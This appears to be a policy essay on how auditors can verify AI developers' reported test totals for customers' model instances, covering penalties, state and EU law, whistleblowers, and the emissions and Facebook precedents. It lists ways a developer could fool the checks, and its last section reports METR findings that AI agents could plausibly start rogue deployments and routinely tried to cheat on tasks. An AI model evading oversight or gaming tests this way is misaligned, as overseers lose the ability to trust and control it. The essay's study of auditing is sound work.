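A cryptographic proof can't show that the test elicited the instance's full ability. If the agreed harness stops every attempt after two minutes, a valid proof will confirm a score that is far too low. The auditor could add a few instances trained to solve about 100 of the 200 tasks under good conditions. If they solve only 40 in the proven run, the harness is too weak or something is blocking them. If they solve 100, the auditor knows the harness works for the skills it thought to train, but a customer's instance may have other skills.

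## Penalties for misreporting

A developer that finds a way around the technical checks still has to consider what would happen if it were caught. Suppose the developer in the running example finds six dangerous instances among the 3,000 and reports none. If it had reported them, it would have switched off memory for its business customers for two months while it fixed the problem, at a cost of $25 million a month, so misreporting saves it $50 million.

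### When misreporting stops paying

Let G be the gain from misreporting, p the probability that the developer is caught and penalised, and F the total penalty. Misreporting loses money on average if

pF > G

If a developer gains $50 million by misreporting and has a 50% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $100 million to deter it. If the chance is only 10%, as when spot checks target the wrong group of instances, the fine must exceed $500 million. A law that caps the fine at $1 million would not deter the developer even if detection were certain, because misreporting would still leave it $49 million better off.

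The probability p must account for proof as well as detection. If auditors detect half of all false reports, and a regulator can prove its case in 40% of those, p is 20% and F must exceed $250 million. Delay also weakens a penalty. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year would treat a $100 million fine due in five years as equivalent to about $62 million today. However, exposure might force the developer to switch off memory, which would cancel its gain. In that case the developer keeps G only if it isn't caught, so the condition becomes pF > (1 − p)G. If p is 50%, an additional penalty of just over $50 million is enough.

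Fines are only part of F. The table gives invented figures for the running example.

| Consequence | Cost if it happens | Chance | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State fine | $1 million | 20% | $0.2 million |
| Refunds to customers | $20 million | 40% | $8 million |
| Exclusion from government contracts | $30 million | 20% | $6 million |
| Lost sales after the news | $100 million | 50% | $50 million |
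| Total | | | $64.2 million |

On these figures, misreporting doesn't pay, but nearly all of the deterrence comes from lost sales. A developer whose customers can't easily switch might lose very few sales. Without the lost-sales row, the average cost falls to $14.2 million and misreporting pays well.

A fine on the company comes out of its shareholders' money, so it may not deter a manager who stands to gain a $500,000 bonus by reporting a false total. At a 10% chance of detection, a personal fine would have to exceed $5 million to outweigh that bonus, and most managers couldn't pay that much. The usual alternative is prison. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report faces up to 20 years. An early version of the California Legislature's *SB1047* (2024) would have created a similar threat for executives at AI developers, by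 requiring the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Honest mistakes are different, since nobody weighs the gain from an error they don't know about, but a penalty can still encourage care. Suppose an extra review of the crash records costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a badly wrong total from 5% to 1%. With a 50% chance of detection and a $1 million fine, the review saves only $20,000 in expected fines (0.04 × 0.5 × $1 million). The fine would have to exceed $10 million for the review to more than pay for itself.

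### State laws on false statements

Several existing laws punish false statements about AI, but none was written for this kind of test. The table shows how far each would apply if a developer sent a false total to a private auditor.

| Law | Largest penalty | Would it cover the false total? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Probably, if the total concerns catastrophic risk |
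| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Possibly, on similar terms |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Probably, on similar terms |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mainly if the total also goes to the European Commission |
| US securities law | No fixed limit on investors' damages | Only if it also misleads investors |
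| US consumer law | Varies, often per violation | Only if it also misleads customers |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety framework. Neither ban is limited to public statements, so both appear to cover a letter to a private auditor.

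It is harder to say whether the number of flagged instances is a statement about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, or a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A false total from a virology test would fit this definition fairly well, but one from the hacking test might not if the flagged instances were dangerous only when a person directed them. A developer could remove some of the doubt by committing in its safety framework to run the tests, because a false statement about running them would then violate the second ban.

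The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If an engineer honestly but carelessly counted 150 crashed copies as unflagged, the developer might meet the first condition but not the second. The exemption leaves a gap because it judges a statement by the circumstances in which the developer made it, and the law doesn't expressly require the developer to correct a reasonable statement that later turns out to be wrong.

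Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these fines, and only against large frontier developers. The law doesn't explain how to count violations. One false total seems to be one violation, but a report with ten false schedules might contain ten. The fine would exceed $100 million only if the Attorney General proved more than 100 violations and won the maximum for each. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million. Even $10 million would have been far too low for the running example.

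Misreporting may also go undetected. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, insider tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable, describing an approach that trusts companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to check their claims. The text of the law is closer to the critics' description, since it gives state officials incident reports and summaries of risk assessments but no power to run tests or inspect a developer's systems. The law does require developers to keep unredacted versions of published documents for five years, which would help to prove a case once someone suspected misreporting.

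New York's original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* reports that a 2026 amendment cut both limits by 90%. The state's attorney general can sue large developers for false statements, but private parties can't, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The final law dropped a requirement for outside audits. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the law may still develop because it gives a new state office rulemaking power.

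Illinois went further on detecting misreporting. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, as the first American law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts in 2028. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and forbids developers to tie the auditor's payment to the result. It also copies California's ban on false statements, including the good-faith exemption.

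The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which is a different task from testing customers' instances. But if the developer's framework promised such tests, the auditor would have grounds to ask for the scores and computing logs behind the reported total. That could raise p considerably. The fines would still be too small, since even a repeat offender would pay at most $3 million per violation.

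California's newest audit laws mostly regulate the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises a law that creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029 and sets standards for their independence. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration. The summary mentions no penalty for a developer that deceives an auditor. A companion law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

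A November 2026 report, announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), recommended compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training and deployment, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If these proposals are adopted and a false total hides an emergency, a shutdown could cost the developer far more than any fine in the current law. At $25 million a month for memory alone, two weeks offline would cost about $12 million.

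### European, securities and consumer law

The EU AI Act has the only fine in the table that clearly grows with company size. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million. The maximum exceeds the $100 million needed in the running example once turnover is above about $3.3 billion. However, the Commission has to set each fine in proportion to the violation and may fine a developer much less than the maximum.

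Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but only in response to the Commission's own requests for information. A false total sent only to a private auditor would not be covered, though it could be if the Commission later asked for the result and the developer repeated it. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can fine a provider that refuses them access. An auditor appointed this way would be in a much stronger position than one working under a private contract. The Commission can fine a provider for negligent as well as intentional violations.

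Under the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, a company may not make an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, or leave out a fact that readers need to avoid being misled. If the developer told shareholders that an independent test had found no dangerous instances, investors who lost money when the truth came out could sue. They would have to show that the reported result mattered to them and that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, so an ordinary counting error wouldn't be enough. A result that the developer sent to the auditor but never mentioned to investors would probably not fall under the rule.

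Consumer law is easier to break by accident, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers on a point that matters to them, even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone. A first offence usually leads to an order to stop, and the company faces large fines only if it violates that order. State law can be harsher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. At that rate, a developer that repeated its false total in letters to 80,000 customers would owe $100 million. It might owe nothing under these laws if it reported the false total only in a single letter to an auditor, because the auditor isn't a customer buying the service.

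The penalty for misreporting can depend as much on who the auditor is as on how the report is worded. Under section 1001 of the US criminal code, knowingly making a materially false statement in a matter before a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. This would apply if a federal body designed the test and received the total directly, but it would apply to a private auditor's test only if the auditor was working on a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction.

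### What a contract can add

The auditor can write penalties into its agreement with the developer, but ordinary contract law limits their size. Damages compensate the injured party, and the auditor's loss from a false total may be only the $2 million it spent on a wasted audit. The two sides could agree on a larger sum in advance, and California courts enforce such clauses between businesses unless the sum was unreasonable when the parties signed. A promise to pay $100 million to an auditor that stood to lose $2 million would be easy to challenge.

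Refunds to customers are easier to justify, because customers paid for a service that was less safe than the developer had claimed. Suppose the developer promises to refund a month's fees to 20,000 business customers if an independent reviewer finds that it materially misreported the result. At an average of $5,000 each, the refunds would total $100 million. Nobody would have to prove intent or wait for a prosecutor, and the amount would grow with the business. A developer would be reluctant to offer such a clause and would probably want to exclude honest mistakes that it had corrected.

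Besides financial penalties, a contract can let the auditor withdraw its opinion, publish the reason and repeat the test at the developer's expense. Publication may do the most harm to a developer that depends on its reputation with banks or hospitals. The contract should also prevent the developer from passing the whole cost of a penalty to an insurer. California doesn't allow insurance to cover a policyholder's wilful wrongdoing, but a policy could still cover carelessness, which would remove much of the developer's reason to take care.

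### People inside the company

Insiders could raise p more than any of these penalties raises F. Suppose 15 engineers know that the total is false, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 54%. If better protection raises each engineer's chance to 10%, the overall chance rises to 79%, and the penalty needed to outweigh a $50 million gain falls from about $93 million to $63 million. Engineers on one team influence one another, so the real figures would differ from these.

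SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. A court can award the employee's legal fees. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

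These protections have two gaps that matter for the test. First, they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who maintains the memory system and noticed that the frozen copies were incomplete might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill, according to the legislature's analysis. Second, the protections cover only reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority over the employee or the problem, so they would not cover an engineer's report to a private auditor. The developer would need to promise in the audit agreement not to punish staff who contact the auditor.

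Illinois has similar protections and adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. None of the three states' AI laws offers a reward, as far as their published provisions show. By contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with more than $1 million in penalties, but only for violations of securities law.

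### Federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed bills that would increase both the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI security weaknesses or violations. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme, and would fine those that deployed a system without complying at least $1 million a day. The fine would reach at least $100 million after 100 days, so it could deter a developer that a single $1 million fine would not. However, the bill concerns government-run tests and wouldn't directly cover a private auditor's totals. Each bill will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress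 doesn't pass it.

The executive branch has preferred voluntary arrangements. Latham & Watkins report that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models. According to WilmerHale, executives of leading AI companies met the president in September and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation. A developer that makes a false statement to a federal agency during a voluntary review can still face legal consequences, but a developer that expects trouble can choose not to take part.

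### What happened with cars

Under rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 1999, carmakers have to test cars that belong to their customers. They borrow cars from private owners once the cars have been driven at least 10,000 miles, and again at 50,000 miles or more. They test the exhaust in a laboratory, at their own expense, and report the results to the EPA. If at least half of the cars in a group fail and the group's average emissions are at least 1.3 times the limit, the carmaker must run more tests, which can lead to a recall. The EPA also borrows cars from owners and tests them itself.

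The arrangement closely resembles the one in the running example, with an official test, a company that runs it on products its customers are using, and an agency that checks some of the results. It didn't expose the test-detecting software that Volkswagen put in diesel cars it sold in the United States from the 2009 model year. An owner's car would pass in both Volkswagen's laboratory and the EPA's. Random selection and honest record-keeping could not have revealed the problem, because the cars and the measurements were genuine. A filter that blocks only the auditor's 200 hacking tasks would evade detection in the same way.

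Outside researchers found the fraud by testing cars on ordinary roads instead of in a laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within the limit. The researchers had expected diesels sold in America to be clean and wanted to show European regulators that clean diesels were possible.

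Volkswagen spent more than a year explaining the results away. It blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall that it said would fix the problem. California's Air Resources Board tested the repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. This threat to future sales appears to have prompted the admission, after sixteen months of questions had failed to do so.

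The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide, nearly 600,000 of them in the United States. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes, including obstruction of justice and importing cars with false statements, and paid $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. Buying back cars, compensating owners and paying for environmental projects cost many billions more, and by 2020 the company put the total at over €31 billion. The total was so high partly because American law sets penalties for each car. At the maximum of $37,500 per car, penalties for the 482,000 cars in the EPA's first notice would have come to about $18 billion. If the law had instead capped the fine at $1 million per false statement, Volkswagen could have treated it as a minor business expense.

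Individuals also went to prison. An American court sentenced the engineer James Liang to 40 months and Oliver Schmidt, who had managed the company's environmental office in Michigan, to seven years. A German court convicted four more former managers and engineers in 2025.

Such penalties should have deterred anyone who expected to be caught, but the later case of Hino Motors suggests that many people think detection is unlikely. Hino, a Japanese truck maker in the Toyota group, also sold engines in the United States. According to the US Justice Department, its engineers altered emissions data, ran tests improperly and invented results for tests they never ran, in applications submitted between 2010 and 2019. The last applications came four years after Volkswagen's confession. In Japan, outside investigators found that misconduct went back to at least 2003. In one durability test, staff had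 replaced part of the exhaust treatment system midway through.

Hino had also given a false assurance in 2016. After a scandal over fuel economy figures at Mitsubishi Motors, Japan's transport ministry asked carmakers to check for similar problems, and Hino reported none. It disclosed the misconduct in Japan only in 2022, after an internal inquiry that began with its North American engines. In 2025, the company agreed to pay more than $1.6 billion in the United States and to stop importing its diesel engines there for five years. The investigators blamed tight deadlines and a culture in which staff could not easily say that a target was unachievable. An AI developer's engineers might be in a similar position if they had to finish three million attempts before a product launch.

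### Leniency for prompt correction

Heavy penalties can also make the information worse. No law discussed here expressly requires a developer to run an outside auditor's test on customers' instances, so a developer that fears the penalty can decline. Suppose an honest developer thinks it has a 2% chance of making a serious mistake and a 50% chance of exposure if it does, and the penalty is $100 million. Its expected penalty for taking part is $1 million. If it values the audit at $500,000, it will decline, and the auditor will get no total. Penalties can also discourage a developer from looking for errors it would have to admit, and from admitting those it finds.

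Making the test compulsory would solve only the first of these problems. Limiting penalties to deliberate fraud would help with all of them, but intent is hard to prove, and a developer could deliberately avoid learning about its errors. It would probably be better to keep the large penalty for errors the developer hides and charge much less for errors it corrects promptly. If the honest developer expected to correct any mistake and pay $5 million, its average cost would fall from $1 million to $100,000, and taking part would be worthwhile.

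The EPA has a policy of this kind, separate from its vehicle tests. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it tells the agency within 21 days and generally fixes the problem within 60. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and violations that the agency or someone else would have found anyway.

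Reducing the penalty for developers that correct their own reports works only if staying silent is risky. Suppose a developer discovers that the zero it reported should have been six, and that correcting the total would mean switching off memory for two months, which costs $50 million. If it stays silent and is exposed, it will pay a $120 million penalty as well as the same $50 million. With a 50% chance of exposure, silence costs $85 million on average, so coming forward is cheaper if the reduced penalty is below $35 million. With a 5% chance, silence costs only $8.5 million on average, and even complete forgiveness won't persuade a developer that cares only about money, because correcting the total would still cost $50 million.

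A dishonest developer could try to exploit leniency by reporting a false total and confessing only when an auditor was about to find it. The timing rule has to prevent this. A correction could earn the lower penalty if it arrived before the auditor raised the problem and before the public random number selected the scores for spot checks. The developer would also have to repay what it had gained from the false report. Illinois applies the same principle on a very small scale, since it can charge a developer $1,000 a day for leaving false information in its registration uncorrected. For a false total about customers' instances, the daily charge would have to be closer to the roughly $800,000 that the developer saves each day by leaving memory switched on.

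## What still depends on the developer's good faith

When a developer reports a total of zero flagged instances, the auditor still takes some of that result on trust, even with signed statements, spot checks, technical proof and the threat of a fine. How much depends on the kind of developer. A careless developer makes honest mistakes. A self-serving developer picks the most favourable option it can defend, but doesn't forge records. A determined deceiver forges records and plans around the checks.

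### Seven assumptions

The table lists what must be true for the total to mean what it appears to mean. The last three columns give an example of what could still go wrong despite the safeguards.

| Assumption | Safeguards | Careless developer | Self-serving developer | Determined deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list of instances is complete | Billing totals, planted accounts, a service that runs only listed instances | Forgets a small regional server | Stretches the permitted exclusions | Runs a second service with its own billing |
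| The copies are genuine | Hashes logged whenever a memory changes, checks by customers | Leaves out a search index | Supplies a nearly empty replica mailbox | Alters three instances early and keeps them altered |
| The test drew out full ability | Outside review of settings, instances of known skill | Uses a harness that suits most customers but not the unusual ones | Keeps quiet about several small improvements | Suppresses skills that the known instances don't have |
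| The developer reported every run | Signed logs, computing records, questions kept inside an enclave | Forgets a rehearsal | Finds a plausible reason for each rerun | Uses machines that keep no log |
| The test got no special treatment | Hidden questions, tasks that look like ordinary work | Runs the copies on overloaded machines | Tightens its filters just before the test | Installs software that recognises the tasks |
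| The auditor can publish | A contractual right to release the totals and disclose redactions | Takes months to approve the text | Calls the awkward evidence a trade secret | Blocks the findings on grounds of confidentiality |
| The developer keeps taking part | A legal duty, or public notice of any withdrawal | Lets the agreement lapse | Changes to a friendlier auditor | Leaves when a bad result is coming |

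Careless errors are the easiest to catch because nobody has hidden the evidence. Self-serving choices are harder to catch because the developer can justify each one, and the damage comes from their combined effect. Suppose a slightly shorter time limit, a sparse replica mailbox and a strict rule for disallowing successes each cut an instance's score by 5%. An instance that would have solved 68 tasks now solves 58 and avoids reaching the 60-task line.

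If each of the seven assumptions had an independent 95% chance of holding, all seven would hold about 70% of the time. This calculation is reasonable for carelessness but too optimistic for deception, because a deceiver looks for the weakest assumption and attacks it. So if the list of instances is still unverified, an auditor who already has good evidence about reruns gains little from collecting more.

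Trust also limits what a larger sample can achieve. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that 1,000 of the million instances are dangerous and an 80% belief that none are. An honest test of 3,000 would miss all 1,000 about 5% of the time, so an honest zero lowers the 20% to about 1%. Now suppose the reader thinks a developer with dangerous instances would fake a zero half the time. The chance of seeing a zero despite the danger rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 52.5%, and the reader's belief falls only to

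(0.2 × 0.525) / (0.2 × 0.525 + 0.8) ≈ 12%

Testing 30,000 instances instead of 3,000 would lower this only to 11%. Checks that caught half of all fakes would lower it to 6%. An auditor should therefore spend any extra money on checks if they doubt the developer, or on a larger sample if they trust the developer.

Hashes and enclaves cannot guarantee the last two assumptions in the table, because a developer can keep perfect records and still refuse to let anyone publish them. Only contracts, laws and public pressure can help with those assumptions.

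### Facebook's data for outside researchers

Facebook has tried both relevant arrangements, giving academics prepared data and running their studies itself. Problems arose in both, and none required forgery.

In 2020, Facebook released a large dataset on the web links its users had shared through Social Science One, a programme that academics had set up to open company data to research. Facebook added random noise to protect users, and researchers could not see the underlying records. In 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that the dataset's figures didn't match those in a report Facebook had just published on its most widely viewed content. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not infer from their activity. It apologised and blamed a technical error.

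Researchers had been working with the data for more than a year by then. The missing users engaged less with political pages than the rest, so studies of political misinformation were especially likely to go wrong. A developer could make the same kind of error if its list of instances came from a database that recorded only customers with a certain setting switched on. Giglietto found the problem by comparing two figures that Facebook had compiled for different purposes, and comparing an instance list with billing records could reveal missing instances in the same way. Giglietto could make his comparison only because the second Facebook figure was public.

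The other arrangement was closer to a developer-run test. For a study of the 2020 American election, 17 academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker designed experiments with researchers at Meta, then called Facebook. Meta's staff handled the raw data and ran the analysis. The academics took no pay from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the content of the papers. These are stronger terms than most evaluators of AI models have had.

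In one experiment, the team switched about 23,000 consenting Facebook users to a chronological feed for three months and compared them with users who kept the normal algorithm. The chronological group saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and the team detected no significant effect on political polarisation. *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023, almost three years after the election. If a test of customers' instances took as long, its results would describe memories and models that no longer existed.

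Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, wrote in *Science* that the research was trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model, because the academics had "independence by permission". He explained that outsiders didn't know enough about Meta's systems to know what to ask for, and that Meta's staff had no clear incentive to tell them. Auditors who ask about a developer's memory system face the same difficulty, because they can ask whether the copies include the search index only if they know there is one.

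A dispute in 2024 showed how this can affect a result. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made 63 temporary emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the time of the election, partly to curb false claims of voter fraud. They estimated that these changes cut views of misinformation in the normal feed by at least 24%. For part of the study, the comparison group had therefore used an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual, and readers could wrongly conclude that the normal algorithm protects people from misinformation. The study's academics stood by their findings. Meta had announced some of the emergency changes at the time, but the study's paper did not account for them.

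An AI developer could do something similar for good reasons, such as tightening its filters against a wave of hacking in the week of the test. The total would then reflect an unusual week. The auditor needs to know what else changed at the company during the test, and usually only the developer can tell them.

### Where the arrangement falls on the assurance scale

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, uses four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much deception an audit of a whole company can withstand.

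| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of black-box access, and company statements taken largely at face value | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents | Skills that need expert elicitation, any intentional concealment | Achievable now |
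| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, sampled logs, interviews and repeated tests | Negligence, cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring, collusion between several parties | Very difficult, possibly early 2027 |
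| AAL-4, very high | Several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Entirely new methods of evasion | Infeasible, possibly late 2027 |

The paper roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who believed the company would exploit every opportunity to cheat, at least when the stakes were very high. The paper connects AAL-4 with arms control, where each side must assume the other may be cheating.

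Placing a single test of customers' instances on this scale takes some judgement. If the developer sends only totals, the arrangement falls below AAL-1, because even an AAL-1 auditor puts its own questions to the system. AAL-1 audits rely heavily on evidence such as signed statements and staff interviews, but that evidence can't replace direct questioning. Planted accounts would bring the arrangement to roughly AAL-1, because the auditor can question those instances directly and see their answers. The auditor would still see only invented customers' instances first-hand.

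Observed re-runs, re-scored transcripts and tests of the model's identity would bring the arrangement close to AAL-2. At that level, an auditor reproduces some of the company's own evaluations and confirms that the model it examined is the one in service. The auditor must still assume that the company is not actively deceiving it, and the spot checks in the running example depend on the same assumption.

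Without re-runs and transcripts, the auditor couldn't rule out cherry-picked results and would have only AAL-1 evidence. Without planted accounts, it would have AAL-2 evidence about the instances on the list, but little except billing records to show that the list was complete. Without signed statements, its direct evidence would be just as strong, but nobody would be answerable for the parts it hadn't checked. Penalties don't change the AAL because they aren't evidence, but they make a developer less willing to exploit the remaining gaps.

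Technical proof is harder to match to an assurance level. Hardware attestation appears in the paper only at AAL-4, but an auditor who used it for this one test would not reach AAL-4 or even AAL-3. An enclave proves only which program ran inside it, while an AAL-3 auditor could also examine any other system the company runs, read relevant internal messages and follow major decisions as people make them. To reach that level, the developer would have to run its entire service under signed logs and accept auditors who stay for years and are paid by someone else.

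*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, and a third party should settle disagreements. Under this rule, an auditor would treat 90,000 unexplained exclusions as a reason for concern and say so in its conclusion, instead of reporting a clean result for the rest.

### What METR says about its own limits

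METR has assessed AI companies from the inside more often than almost any other organization. When it announced its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, it acknowledged that it had to assume many of the company's answers were given in good faith, and that its practices at the time would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review.

Its terms have varied from one assessment to the next.

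| Assessment | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Review the text before publication | Whether the report's redactions were reasonable, and whether any bore on METR's disagreements |
| Pilot at four companies, February to March 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently | That a redaction existed, if METR considered it highly relevant to its conclusions |
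| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve the text, and block conclusions that rested on non-public information | Anything that rested only on public information |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |

In the first assessment, METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. METR had a similar understanding with OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned in a footnote that, because OpenAI had the legal right to block some conclusions, the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". The understanding held both times, but METR's conclusions were also fairly favourable to each company, and an informal promise is harder to rely on when the conclusion would stop a product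 launch.

The four-company pilot was better in one respect, since no participant had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only small edits for accuracy or to add information. METR stands by its conclusions, but it says that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected both the pilot's design and its decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

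Each of those decisions is sensible, and most careful writers leave out claims they can't defend. But an auditor who needs the developer's permission for next year's test will tend to resolve close calls in the developer's favour. Paying the auditor differently doesn't remove this pressure. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Of the 15 evaluation reports it lists, 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three all concern models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their weights, so METR needed nobody's permission. An auditor can't test customers' private instances that way, so the tests end if the developer ends the arrangement.

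In the November 2026 assessment, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic extensively redacted the evidence. Anthropic said this protected confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, since another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence.

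The hidden material would be different in a test of customers' instances, but readers would be in much the same position. They would see that 3 of 3,000 instances crossed the line, and perhaps that the auditor didn't find this alarming because all three belonged to security companies, but they couldn't check whether that explanation was sound.

### Whether cooperation is worth the credibility it lends

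The best argument for cooperating on these terms is that it has already produced evidence that the public would not otherwise have and that is unflattering to the companies involved. In the four-company pilot, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have made these deployments very hard to stop. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* highlights another finding, that agents routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tasks, often in elaborate ways.

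Access can also improve what a company publishes. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's sabotage report. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. In 2026, METR used a private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied research was running 1.97 times as fast as before. Brinsa recounts that METR thought "roughly two" would have told the public more than the company's "less than two". Outsiders could not have made that criticism from the public version alone.

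An evaluator that cooperates with a developer can still criticize it. In May 2026, METR stated publicly that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR accepted the conclusion on the basis of other evidence. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see the information and share their evidence and conclusions. This case doesn't show how other developers would react to criticism, or how Anthropic would react to a far more damaging finding.

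The opposing argument is that outsiders will give these assessments more weight than the terms justify. A hospital choosing an AI system may read that an independent organisation tested 3,000 instances and found none dangerous. It probably won't read the footnote explaining that the developer ran the test, could edit the report and was free to withdraw. The hospital would rely on the system more than if there had been no test, which would be harmful if the reported total is wrong.

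Silent withdrawal, which METR's pilot allowed, makes this worse because developers with bad results can leave unnoticed. Suppose six developers start a round of tests and two leave after seeing their own totals. The published report would cover four developers with acceptable results, and readers would assume they represent the industry. An auditor of customers' instances can avoid this fairly easily by announcing the participants before the first test, so that readers can see whose results are missing.

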